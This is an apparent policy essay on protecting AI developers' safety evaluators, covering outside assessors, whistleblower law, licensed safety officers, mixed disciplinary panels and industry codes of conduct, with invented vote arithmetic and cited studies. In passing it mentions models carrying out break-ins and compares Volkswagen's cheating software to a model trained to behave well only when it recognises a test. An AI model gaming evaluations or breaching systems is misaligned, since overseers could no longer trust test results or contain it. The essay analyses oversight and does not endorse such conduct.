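| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can speak only to some employees and have no access to Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion happens. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor under these terms might notice that a model was dangerous without learning that a manager had cut its testing short.

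The publication rules could have been worse. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The need for confirmation may make it safer for a junior tester to talk to Apollo, but it also means Apollo cannot publish a claim based on her word alone.

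The outsiders do not have much leverage. WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on and may have conflicts of interest. A safety team may gain some expertise and perhaps some courage from outside allies, but it does not gain much power if those allies depend on the same executives it does.

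### Whistleblower protection

Most US legal protection for AI staff who speak up is still a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a security vulnerability or a violation. Violations would include a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, which might well cover the dropped cyber tests.

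California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law does not list nonprofit evaluators or industry panels among those who may receive a report, so a junior tester who sent the original test plan to a panel might have less protection than if she had sent it to the attorney general.

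Congress could also replace the state law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a package of bills from representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would turn frontier safety rules in California, New York and Illinois into federal ones. The June 2026 draft had its own whistleblower protections, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, so staff could gain or lose protection depending on the final text.

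For now, public attention may be the main protection for somebody who talks to a nonprofit. The House Democrats wrote to OpenAI asking it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and sent it 11 sets of questions about the dismissals and the incidents. The letter may embarrass the company but cannot force it to rehire anyone.

### How an outside duty could protect the team

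Suppose a safety lead would lose her licence if she signed off on an evaluation she knew was incomplete. If her manager offers only two weeks for the evaluation, she can tell him she isn't allowed to sign, which is easier than telling him she doesn't want to. Strümke and colleagues argued that any licensed replacement would have to refuse too.

Thomas's plan for a self-regulatory organisation is the most developed version of this idea. Each developer would designate safety officers, and those who sign required evaluations might need a licence from the organisation. The officers from all the companies would form a standing committee with direct access to the organisation's board. Thomas bases this on the body that sets reliability standards for the North American electricity grid, where a committee of industry experts can alert the board to new risks. He hopes the organisation would become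 a professional home for safety staff, like the professional bodies for actuaries and lawyers.

Through the committee, the safety lead would gain allies who understood her work. If three other developers had needed six weeks for similar tests, their officers could say so, and her manager could no longer claim she was being fussy. She could also warn the organisation's board about a general problem without waiting for her own executives to agree that it was one. The internal teams under the White House accord would report to their own company's board, so they would have no such outside route.

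The licence would also be portable, which changes the evaluators' game described earlier. In that game, an evaluator who refused alone got nothing, and only a sanction above 4 was sure to make her refuse. Suppose the licence lets an evaluator who refuses alone find a job worth 3 at another developer. If her colleague signs, she now gets 3 by refusing and 4 − *s* by signing, where *s* is the expected sanction, so she refuses once *s* is above 1. The threshold was already 1 if her colleague refuses, so a sanction above 1 is now enough to make her refuse whatever he does.

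A portable licence helps a safety officer only if other developers want to hire her. Some would value an officer who had refused to sign, because regulators and customers would trust her signature. Others would see her as someone who delays launches. If every developer is racing to release, she may have the same argument at her next employer.

Retaliation would also be harder to hide. OpenAI said that it keeps employment matters private and that arguing publicly with the three researchers would not be productive. A panel could read the messages in confidence and publish whether they supported the stated reason, without revealing how the models work. Its finding would either independently confirm OpenAI's account or show the researchers' next employers that the researchers were right.

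Thomas's plan would do less to protect the other parts of independence. The company would still pay its safety officers, choose their managers and control their computing power, and he proposes no rule against dismissing them. The licence would help by making dismissal less ruinous and more visible, but it would not give the officers real job security.

### How it could make the team worse

Thomas counts personal accountability among the ways to empower safety officers, but he does not discuss what happens to an officer whose signed evaluation turns out to be wrong. This will happen to honest officers, because the tests are still poor. An officer could run all six weeks of tests, sign in good faith and still miss a dangerous ability. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who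 studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex.

A simple calculation shows how liability could affect the officer's judgement. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a serious flaw that the tests missed. Suppose that delaying the launch for more tests costs everyone together $10 million, and releasing a flawed model costs them $1 billion. If further testing would find the flaw, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 1 per cent. For the officer, however, refusing to sign brings bad feeling and lost favours that are as bad as losing a month's pay, while signing for a flawed model brings whatever penalty the panel imposes.

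| Penalty for a wrong signature | She refuses when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| A reprimand, worth 2 months' pay | 50% |
| Loss of licence, worth 5 years' pay | 1.7% |
| End of career, worth 20 years' pay | 0.4% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If the penalty is a reprimand, she signs for many models she should hold back. If it is the loss of her licence, her choices are close to what everyone else would want. If it would end her career, she also holds back models whose risk is between 0.4 and 1 per cent, though people would be better off if those were released. A panel can avoid much of this excess caution by punishing dishonest or careless signatures but not honest mistakes. She would have to trust the panel to tell the difference, though, perhaps a year later and after a disaster.

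The rule in the sign-off case punishes only people who *know* that an evaluation is incomplete, which gives the lead a reason not to find out. She could have a junior colleague assemble the results, then sign the summary after asking few questions. A rule that also covered what she should have known would stop that, but it would put more officers who acted honestly at risk.

Thomas's plan may be convenient for a safety officer's manager. The developer designates its own safety officers, so it could choose someone young, ambitious and reluctant to make trouble. If the model later causes harm, the company can point to the licensed professional who approved it, whereas without the licence people might have asked who set the launch date.

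Written records are another problem. The lead's message that she would have liked more time is useful to a panel because she wrote it casually to a colleague. Once evaluators know that a panel reads such messages, many will stop writing them. The OpenAI case suggests that this could happen quickly. Korbak says that people across Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as a basic security practice, and he and Balesni say that OpenAI's leaders cited such messages as a reason for the firings. OpenAI says that its staff were not authorised to use Signal, the messaging app, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. An evaluator who keeps her messages could thus get into trouble with a panel, but deleting them could get her into trouble with her employer. The safest course would be to raise important concerns only in person, which would leave no record to search when the next model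 shows the same problem.

A company could also use the panel against its own staff. Most professional codes include a duty to protect confidential information, so a developer that had fired three researchers for mishandling it could ask the panel to revoke their licences. If the panel agreed, rightly or wrongly, they could no longer work at any developer. The portable credential that protects the lead when she refuses to sign would then also expose her to losing work everywhere if the panel upheld one employer's accusation.

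Outsiders may have interests of their own. All twenty representatives who wrote to OpenAI belong to one party, while President Trump has called the warnings about AI "hoaxes". A panel with members from both sides could argue about whether to slow down AI development when it should be asking what one evaluator knew. The representatives also asked in their letter what the three researchers shared and with whom. That is a fair question for the company, but answering it would expose the private conversations of the people the letter is meant to help.

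Having rivals on the cross-firm committee is a risk. An officer who reports an emerging danger to it also tells competitors something about her company's unreleased model, possibly including the kind of design information that Anthropic withholds even from METR. Her employer would probably give her a list of topics she may not raise, and the committee would then hear mostly of problems everyone already knew about.

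### What each view predicts

The two views give different predictions about what would happen after a panel with outside members began to judge safety staff:

| | Protective view | Threatening view |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | More, and earlier, including from junior staff | More formal reports, fewer candid warnings |
| Releases delayed | More, and extra tests often find real problems | Many delays that find nothing, or few because signers avoid learning of gaps |
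| Staff turnover | Fewer dismissals and protest resignations; more moves to safety jobs elsewhere | Signing jobs stay vacant; experienced people move to roles without a signature |

The number of reports alone would often fail to distinguish the two views. Suppose a developer's safety staff filed 4 formal reports in the year before the panel and 20 in the year after. Supporters of either view could claim that as a success. It would be more useful to know when the reports were filed and whether they contained anything new to the company. If 15 of the 20 came on the day before a launch and listed limitations that everyone knew about, the staff were probably protecting themselves. If most came in the second week of a six-week test plan, somebody could still act on them.

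The number of delays also needs careful interpretation. A panel that worked well might cause several delays in its first year and almost none later, because managers would stop asking for two-week schedules. But few delays could equally mean that officers had learned to sign off without checking. Outside researchers could help distinguish these explanations by testing the models after release. If they kept finding dangers that the dropped tests would have caught, the low number of delays would be a bad sign.

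Turnover is the hardest to interpret. Thomas's portable licence is supposed to help people leave, so whether a higher rate is good news could depend on whether they took safety jobs at other developers or left the field. Outside scrutiny might also lead employees to resign by revealing something they didn't know. Coxon described METR's report on the Hugging Face incident as a shock and resigned within days of it. He wouldn't appear in any count of departing safety staff, because his job was to train the models.

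## Whether outside members change what panels decide

Both views of how a panel would affect safety teams assume that its outside members change the rulings. If they don't, having a retired magistrate on the panel would do little to help or harm the safety lead in the sign-off case. Mixed panels have judged doctors and police officers for long enough to produce some evidence, but most of it consists of sanction counts, with little information on how individual members voted.

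### Five votes

Imagine a panel of five that decides by simple majority. Each insider votes to sanction with probability 0.4 and each outsider with probability 0.7, and nobody influences anybody else. (The numbers are invented.) Five insiders impose a sanction if at least three of them vote for it, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

The same kind of sum gives the results for panels with outsiders, and for panels that need four votes instead of three.

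| Outsiders on the panel | Sanctions if three votes are enough | Sanctions if four votes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 9% |
| 1 | 42% | 13% |
| 2 | 54% | 20% |
| 3 | 66% | 29% |

On a five-member panel, two outsiders make a sanction more likely than not, even when insiders hold most of the seats. But the voting rule matters as much as who holds the seats. A panel with three outsiders that needs four votes sanctions less often than a panel of five insiders that needs three. Companies that wanted to limit outsiders' influence could therefore give them a majority but require one more vote for a sanction. The ACM already has a roughly similar rule, which requires three-fourths of its council to agree before it finds a breach.

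Outsiders may also defer. Suppose they can't follow the test logs and vote as insiders would, each favouring a sanction with probability 0.4. A five-member panel deciding by majority then sanctions in 32 per cent of cases, however many of its members are outsiders. If two outsiders instead copy the majority of the three insiders, the panel sanctions in 35 per cent of cases. The rate would also be 32 per cent if the outsiders had sincerely agreed with the insiders from the start, so the results alone can't show whether they deferred or already held the same views.

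Real panel members hear the same evidence and argue with each other, so their votes are not independent. The table is only a guide to what to look for: how many outsiders there are, whether they see cases differently from the insiders, and whether they act on those differences.

### Sixty-five medical boards

American states leave the discipline of doctors to medical boards, whose members are mostly doctors. Law and Hansen (2009), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, used data on 65 of these boards from 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. On average, a board took about 7 disciplinary actions a year for every 1,000 doctors.

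Law and Hansen compared changes within each board over time, because states differ in other ways that would distort a simple comparison of boards with many outsiders and boards with few. They tested whether discipline rose more at boards whose share of non-doctors rose between two of those years than at boards whose share stayed the same. This removes the effect of any difference between states that doesn't change over time, and of any trend that affects the whole country.

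| Change on the board | Extra actions per 1,000 doctors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Non-doctors go from none of the seats to all of them | 4.96 | 5.56 |
| Board becomes independent of state government | 1.66 | 0.90 |
| One more board member per 1,000 doctors | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| One more full-time staff member per 1,000 doctors | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The standard error measures how far chance could have moved an estimate, and researchers usually want an estimate to be about twice as large as its standard error. Only the estimate for board size easily passes this test. The estimates for independence and staff pass a looser test, and the estimate for outsiders passes neither.

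The estimate is too imprecise to show that outsiders make no difference. No board went from all doctors to none, so it is more useful to look at a smaller change. If one seat in five passes from a doctor to an outsider, the estimate implies about 14 per cent more discipline than average, with a 95 per cent range from 17 per cent less to 45 per cent more. In the invented panel, the first outsider raised sanctions from 32 to 42 per cent of cases, an increase of about a third, which is well inside that range. The data are therefore consistent both with outsiders having no effect and with their having the full effect that the vote arithmetic predicts.

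The share of outsiders varied little across the boards Law and Hansen studied. Most had between 10 and 30 per cent, and none had an outside majority. Law and Hansen believe that boards usually need near-unanimity to act, so even a minority could have real influence, but they had no data on the boards' voting rules. That influence may also work against sanctions, because a lone outsider can help to block a sanction that needs nearly everyone's agreement but can't impose one.

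In this study, an independent board is one that can discipline doctors without consulting another part of the state government, though it is not independent of doctors. Boards that gained this freedom disciplined about 24 per cent more than the average. Law and Hansen suggest that some politicians want weak enforcement, for example because doctors' organisations give to their campaigns. An AI panel that the White House could overrule might have a similar problem. But the finding rests on the boards that changed status, and there can't have been many, since the number of independent boards only moved between 44 and 48. These boards also had a legal power to take away licences, which SAFA would lack.

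In a state with 20,000 doctors, one more staff member per 1,000 doctors means hiring 20 people, and the estimate implies about six more disciplinary actions a year. Adding 20 board members would bring about 23 more, but few states would appoint that many, so that estimate is mostly relevant to boards that oversee few doctors. The pattern held up fairly well when Law and Hansen used raw counts of actions instead. A board's current features also did not predict its discipline in earlier years, as they might have if some hidden trend were driving both.

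Law and Hansen report that an older study by Dolan and Urban, using data from 1960 to 1977, did find that boards with more non-doctors disciplined doctors more often. That study did not control for fixed differences between states, so those differences may explain the result. Alternatively, outsiders may have had more effect at the time. In the mid-1960s boards disciplined about 0.06 per cent of doctors a year, and few people complained about it. By the 1990s doctors were under pressure from malpractice suits, consumer groups and insurers to deal with bad colleagues, so a lay member who wanted the same thing would have added less. AI developers are under heavy pressure now, after a summer of break-ins by their models. If the older result is right, outsiders would be most useful in a quieter year, though fewer people would then insist on having them.

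Other features of a board evidently matter a great deal. Oshel and Steinbrook (2024), in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, found that Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors, while the board in neighbouring Indiana took 0.17. They see no reason to think that Ohio's doctors behave eleven times worse. Doctors dominate nearly all American boards, so small differences in the number of lay members are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Pennsylvania's main board reported 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023, a fall that was probably too fast for changes in membership to explain.

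### Tennessee and the British tribunals

Britain has doctors' panels with outside majorities, which Law and Hansen couldn't find in America. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2024) compares these British tribunals with Tennessee's medical board. Allensworth and Gallagher coded five years of decisions from Tennessee and two years, 2019 and 2020, from the UK. They counted a sanction as severe if it stopped the doctor from practising, at least temporarily. They counted reprimands, fines, courses and conditions on practice as modest.

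| | Tennessee | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Cases coded | 264 | 218 |
| Severe sanctions | 149 (56%) | 192 (88%) |
| Severe sanctions for sexual misconduct | 67% | 95% |
| Severe sanctions for fraud | 63% | 89% |
| Complaints in 2018 | 1 per 7 doctors | 1 per 30 doctors |
| Serious penalties in 2018 | 1 per 535 doctors | 1 per 1,300 doctors |

The difference between 56 and 88 per cent is about the same as the difference in the vote arithmetic between a panel with no outsiders and one with three. The British tribunals usually consist of a chair, who is normally a lawyer, a lay member and a doctor. In the six months before the first Covid lockdown, lay people outnumbered doctors in 71 per cent of new cases. The outsiders may account for the difference, but these figures don't establish that they do.

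But the two systems differ in many other ways. British tribunal members apply for the job, are paid and train for several days before they start, while Tennessee's board members are volunteers who also run medical practices. A lawyer chairing a tribunal may be quicker than a doctor to suspect that a witness is lying. The tribunal must also follow the GMC's sanctions guidance, which comes with more than forty further documents, and a court can overturn a decision that ignores it. In cases of sexual misconduct, the guidance steers tribunals away from warnings and towards suspension or removal. Tennessee's policy defines sexual misconduct at some length but lets the board choose whatever sanction it "deems necessary to protect the public".

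Three British doctors with that guidance and a lawyer to advise them might have been just as severe. Allensworth and Gallagher's leading example supports this possibility. A British doctor had given a friend drugs on the day the friend died of a suspected overdose. A court acquitted her of homicide but convicted her of drug offences, and a tribunal suspended her. After it emerged that she had misled that tribunal, a later one removed her from the register. Of the six panels that sat at various stages of her case, three had two doctors and one lawyer. A better test would compare British panels with lay majorities to those with medical majorities, since both use the same guidance. Allensworth and Gallagher count the two types but don't compare their sanctions.

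The two sets of cases also reached the panels by different routes. In the UK, case examiners refer only the more serious complaints, and a doctor whose case is referred can't negotiate a private settlement. According to a note in the paper, 632 of the 842 British cases that passed initial sorting in 2023 ended in private. The Tennessee sample includes many negotiated settlements. A tribunal that hears only serious cases will naturally impose severe sanctions in most of them.

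Tennessee imposes more than twice as many serious penalties per doctor as the UK, but a smaller share of complaints there lead to one, at 1.3 per cent against 2.3 per cent in the UK. Allensworth and Gallagher suspect that American doctors commit more misconduct because they have more ways to profit from it, such as selling prescriptions. They may be right, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the true rate of misconduct in either place. Comparisons within one type of offence are more convincing, although the figures for sexual misconduct rest on only 50 cases across both countries.

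A high rate of sanctions isn't necessarily good, either. Suppose insiders vote to sanction 70 per cent of guilty defendants and 10 per cent of innocent ones, while outsiders vote to sanction 90 per cent and 50 per cent. A panel of five insiders deciding by majority vote would sanction 84 per cent of the guilty and about 1 per cent of the innocent. Replacing three of the insiders with outsiders would raise those rates to 96 per cent and 20 per cent. A safety lead who had run every test in good faith would much prefer the panel of insiders. None of these medical studies can distinguish strictness towards the guilty from strictness towards the innocent, because none has an independent record of who was guilty.

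The British evidence does support written guidance on sanctions, which costs little and works whoever sits on the panel. An AI code could state that a person who knowingly signs off an incomplete evaluation should normally face suspension, and list circumstances that would reduce the sanction, such as a written protest. The lead's message to her manager might then count as a listed reason for a lighter sanction, and neither a magistrate nor a rival company's executive would have to rely on instinct.

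### What public members bring

Allensworth and Gallagher think Law and Hansen's result may be weak because public members on boards run by doctors sense that their role is limited and defer to the doctors. This is plausible, and what researchers know about public members makes it more so, but none of these studies measured deference directly.

*The Role and Value of Public Members in Health Care Regulatory Governance* (Johnson, Arnhart and colleagues, 2019) used a survey and interviews from 2016 to study the national bodies that accredit, test and certify American doctors. Public members held 9 to 15 per cent of the seats on average, depending on how strictly each body defined "public". The drug companies' appeal board has nine outsiders among its 17 members, but at those rates it would have two or three. The public members' main difficulty was that they didn't know the field.

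Wojcieszak (2021), in *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards*, found that public members made up at least a quarter of the voting members on nearly half of state medical boards. More than half of these public members had no measurable medical background. Wojcieszak discusses whether public members need such a background, especially in patient safety.

AI panels face a trade-off between expertise and independence when choosing outside members. An outsider who has designed model tests won't need an insider to explain a log, but may have picked up the insiders' view of what counts as normal. Suppose insiders vote to sanction with probability 0.4, and an outside expert does so with probability 0.5 and never defers to them. A lay member starts at 0.7 but votes like an insider in half of all cases, which lowers the average to 0.55. Under majority voting, a panel of two insiders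 and three such experts would sanction in 42.5 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent if the three outsiders were lay members. The lay members therefore make slightly more difference, and would continue to do so unless they deferred in more than two-thirds of cases.

Training could reduce the deference. Johnson and colleagues suggest a more intensive introduction for public members and a clearer explanation of their role. In AI, however, the obvious people to give that training work for the developers. Panel members who learned about model testing from the companies' own staff might come to see two weeks of testing as normal.

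Outsiders can also influence a panel without outvoting anyone. Johnson and colleagues report that boards valued public members for keeping their attention on the public. If a single outsider made four insiders explain themselves, and this raised each insider's chance of voting to sanction from 0.4 to 0.5, the panel would sanction in about 57 per cent of cases, more than with two outsiders whom the insiders ignore. The evidence for this effect is weak because it comes from asking boards and their public members about the value of public members, and few people would tell a researcher that a colleague on their board contributes nothing. Still, the possible effect is a reason to keep at least one outsider on even a small panel.

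### When the insiders are the strict ones

In the English and Welsh police, unlike in the earlier examples, the outsiders may have been more lenient than the insiders. In January 2016 the government replaced the chief officers who chaired misconduct hearings with independent lawyers, known as legally qualified chairs. Hearings had already become public in May 2015, according to the Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner's *LQP Handbook* (2024), which gives both dates. Each lawyer sat with a police superintendent and an independent member, according to *Historical and future trends in misconduct outcomes* (Ladenburg, 2025), so outsiders held two of the three seats.

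The Police Federation (2022), which represents rank-and-file officers, campaigned to keep the lawyers because it thought they made hearings fair and transparent. Police chiefs wanted the old system back. The National Police Chiefs' Council (2023) complained that a panel could find an officer guilty of gross misconduct, which is serious enough to justify dismissal, and still let the officer stay. The chief constable then had to keep employing someone they wanted to sack. In its *Dismissals Review Report*, the Home Office accepted this complaint and concluded that the balance had to shift back towards the chiefs, though it still valued independence and openness.

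Each side behaved as if the lawyers were more lenient than the chiefs. In the vote arithmetic, this means swapping the probabilities, so that insiders vote to sanction with probability 0.7 and outsiders with probability 0.4. A panel of five insiders then sanctions in 84 per cent of cases, and replacing three of them with outsiders lowers this to 54 per cent, so the outsiders now protect the accused.

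A chief constable is an insider but also an employer, whose force looks bad when a disgraced officer keeps his job. A fellow sergeant would probably see the same case differently. Industry members of the AI panel could also differ from one another. An executive from a rival developer, who has launch dates to meet too, might sympathise with the manager who cut the tests and be quite hard on the safety lead, whose signature makes it easy to assign blame. A safety lead from another company might do the reverse. A code that binds both individuals and firms would therefore need to specify which insiders sit in which cases, and outsiders would be most useful to a defendant who has no natural ally among the insiders.

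It is harder to establish whether the lawyers were more lenient. The chiefs pointed to the results of hearings they had led themselves while lawyers chaired most of the others. But by the council's own account, chiefs led some hearings in which the evidence was incontrovertible. A high rate of dismissals in those cases shows only that the evidence was strong. A fair test would exclude them and compare ordinary hearings on similar charges in the same force shortly before and after January 2016.

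The effect of the next reform is even harder to isolate. The government announced in August 2023 that chiefs would chair panels again and the lawyers would become advisers. The Metropolitan Police Federation (2023) notes that panels would still decide by majority, but that a finding of gross misconduct would now lead to dismissal unless there were exceptional circumstances. If dismissals rise, the cause could be the new chairs, the new default or both. Any hearings held under the new chairs but before the new default would be especially useful for separating the two effects. There may be some, because the Home Office (2024) divided the reforms into three stages and put the change of panel members in the first.

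Police forces also finalised 7,108 cases in the year to March 2025, 16 per cent more than the year before, according to the Home Office's *Police misconduct, England and Wales*. If forces are pursuing weaker cases than they used to, the share that ends in dismissal could fall even if the chair is strict.

### Parliament and research ethics

British MPs have gradually given outsiders a larger role. The House of Commons Committee on Standards considers whether MPs have broken their code of conduct. Lay members joined it in 2013, gained the vote in 2019, and now hold as many seats as the MPs. Since 2020, an Independent Expert Panel with no MPs on it has decided sanctions in cases of bullying, harassment and sexual misconduct.

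But only the whole House can suspend an MP. The committee had recommended a 30-day suspension for Owen Paterson, who had broken the rules on paid lobbying, but in November 2021 MPs voted to put it off. The government backed down the next day after a public outcry, and Paterson resigned. The panel's 66 per cent therefore has to be multiplied by the chance that the insiders' assembly will confirm the sanction. An AI trade body whose member companies had to approve every expulsion would have the same second vote, and a public outcry would be less likely because far fewer people would probably be following it.

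Research ethics boards are a weaker comparison because they approve studies in advance and don't punish misconduct. In the United States, federal rules require at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. The same person can fill both roles. That person would almost always lose a contested vote, but can still get a confusing consent form rewritten because the researchers would rather revise it than wait another month. A community representative who saw an AI developer's test plan before the tests began could have the same kind of influence while there was still time to change the plan.

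### Outsiders and investigators

These cases suggest that an AI panel's outsiders would matter most when they hold a majority large enough to decide the case and the industry members share the defendant's interests. The manager's case would probably fit, because many executives in the industry may have shortened a test themselves and a ruling against him would be awkward for them. Outsiders would matter less in a case about whether a test result was statistically sound, since most of them would have to rely on an expert's judgment.

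Law and Hansen's result on staff points to another limit: a panel can rule only on the cases it gets. Suppose AI companies breach the code 100 times in a year. This table shows how many of those breaches would end in a sanction, using the vote arithmetic given at the start.

| | 20 breaches reach the panel | 40 breaches reach the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Five insiders | 6 | 13 |
| Three outsiders, two insiders | 13 | 26 |

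Doubling the number of cases has as much effect as giving outsiders a majority, but the industry may find it harder to accept. Allensworth and Gallagher point out that American boards get most of their money from licence fees, which the professionals on them have an interest in keeping low. The boards therefore can't afford to look for misconduct and have to wait for complaints. Developers who paid for their own panel would have the same interest in keeping fees low. They could appoint three admired outsiders at little cost and save money by not hiring the investigators who would have found the original six-week test plan.

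## Whether a self-written code binds its authors

Developers who can keep their own panel short of investigators may find other ways around a code they wrote. The code binds them only if it changes what people do at work, breaches have consequences, and someone can overrule the companies when they would rather ignore the result. Researchers have studied some of these conditions among programmers, chemical companies and stockbrokers. Meta has tried another since 2020, when it began letting outsiders overrule some of its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

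### Reading the code before signing

The safety lead might have reread the ACM's code the evening before she signed. The closest evidence on whether that would have helped comes from *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM's code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

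Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, most adapted from problems that programmers had described online. Each had two possible actions and an "unsure" option. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

One dilemma was modelled on the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the conduct code would have built the cheating software, and so would 21 of the 56 who didn't see it. An AI developer who trained a model to behave well only when it recognised a test would be doing much the same.

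The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. If the code had changed the answers of 15 professionals in every 100, a study of this size would have missed it about two times in three. On the dilemma about a responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code gave the more popular answer, against 59 per cent of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The comparison group had also just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM's code with a general appeal to good conduct. Nobody in the experiment could be punished for a bad answer, as a developer could be by a panel.

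McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect. They modeled their ACM experiment on one of those two, Cleek and Leonard's study of business students. Nobody seems to have repeated the ACM experiment with a panel and a penalty, which would be a more useful test for AI developers.

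Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, pooled some three decades of research on how the person, the issue and the workplace influence unethical choices at work. After they accounted for other features of the workplace, having a code made no detectable difference, but people in workplaces that enforced their codes made clearly fewer unethical choices.

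The finding about enforcement supports the case for a panel, but the evidence for it is thin. *Good apples in good barrels*, a later article, points out that it comes from a limited number of studies. Much of the pooled research is also correlational. A company with honest managers may both enforce its code and have little misconduct to punish, so a survey of its staff would overstate the effect of enforcement.

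Kish-Gephart and colleagues were surprised to find that several factors predicted people's behavior better than their stated intentions did. McNamara and colleagues measured only intentions, so their experiment may understate what a code can do. However, the main finding of *Good apples in good barrels* is that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. In the sign-off case, a panel might therefore have the most influence on the safety lead, who was already uneasy, and the least on a manager who thought the tests were a formality.

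The students' answers also hint that publishing cases might influence developers' decisions. When asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 of the 63 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 would have built the cheating software, compared with about 27 per cent of the others. The comparison was not randomised, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But the ACM keeps its cases mostly confidential, so its members have few such stories to remember.

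### The chemical industry's code

American chemical companies had a detailed code with almost no penalties, and government data show how their pollution changed afterwards. Their trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

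The practices required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's board, made up of chemical executives, could expel a company that persistently ignored the code. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study, published in 2000, the board had never expelled a company for ignoring the code.

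King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that figure. This let them compare a large paint factory with other large paint factories rather than with a small soap maker.

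Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. A dirty company may join in good faith because it has more to learn from its peers, but membership can also reassure neighbours and customers who cannot check its record. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was too uncertain to count as evidence of harm. They found no sign in either analysis that the programme had helped.

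The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the same years, and a trade association could have credited its code with the drop. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 per cent since 2017. The figure covers only members, so it doesn't show whether they did better than other companies. An AI body could have a worse version of this problem, because if every large developer joined, there would be no similar companies outside to compare them with.

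King and Lenox caution that their models explain only a small part of why some plants improved and others didn't, and that members may simply have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members. Still, the programme resembles the White House accord in an important way, because both tell companies to have controls but let them decide most of what those controls are.

In 2005 the association began requiring its members to be certified by independent auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at other chemical plants over the same period, and found that certification had no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third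 party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach on 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

The auditors may have been honest. They certified that a company had a system for setting and meeting environmental goals, but certification did not require any particular level of emissions. An auditor could similarly certify that an AI developer had a written test plan and a procedure for changing it. The manager who cut testing from six weeks to two might have followed that procedure.

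These studies are better evidence about checking than about punishment. King and Lenox had suggested that industry codes may need explicit sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". Certification provided outsiders and some information, but no panel that punished companies for polluting. The disappointing results are therefore a warning about relying on auditors alone, as the accord largely does, but only weak evidence against a panel that can impose a serious penalty.

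The chemical industry also had outside advisers. In *Environmental Ethics*, a former member of its trade association's Public Advisory Panel describes seven years of examining the association's claims. He concludes that self-regulation can partly succeed, but not nearly enough to protect the public. The panel no longer existed by the end of 2000, and its successor lasted until 2006. Community representatives on an AI panel would be just as vulnerable if the companies could abolish their seats.

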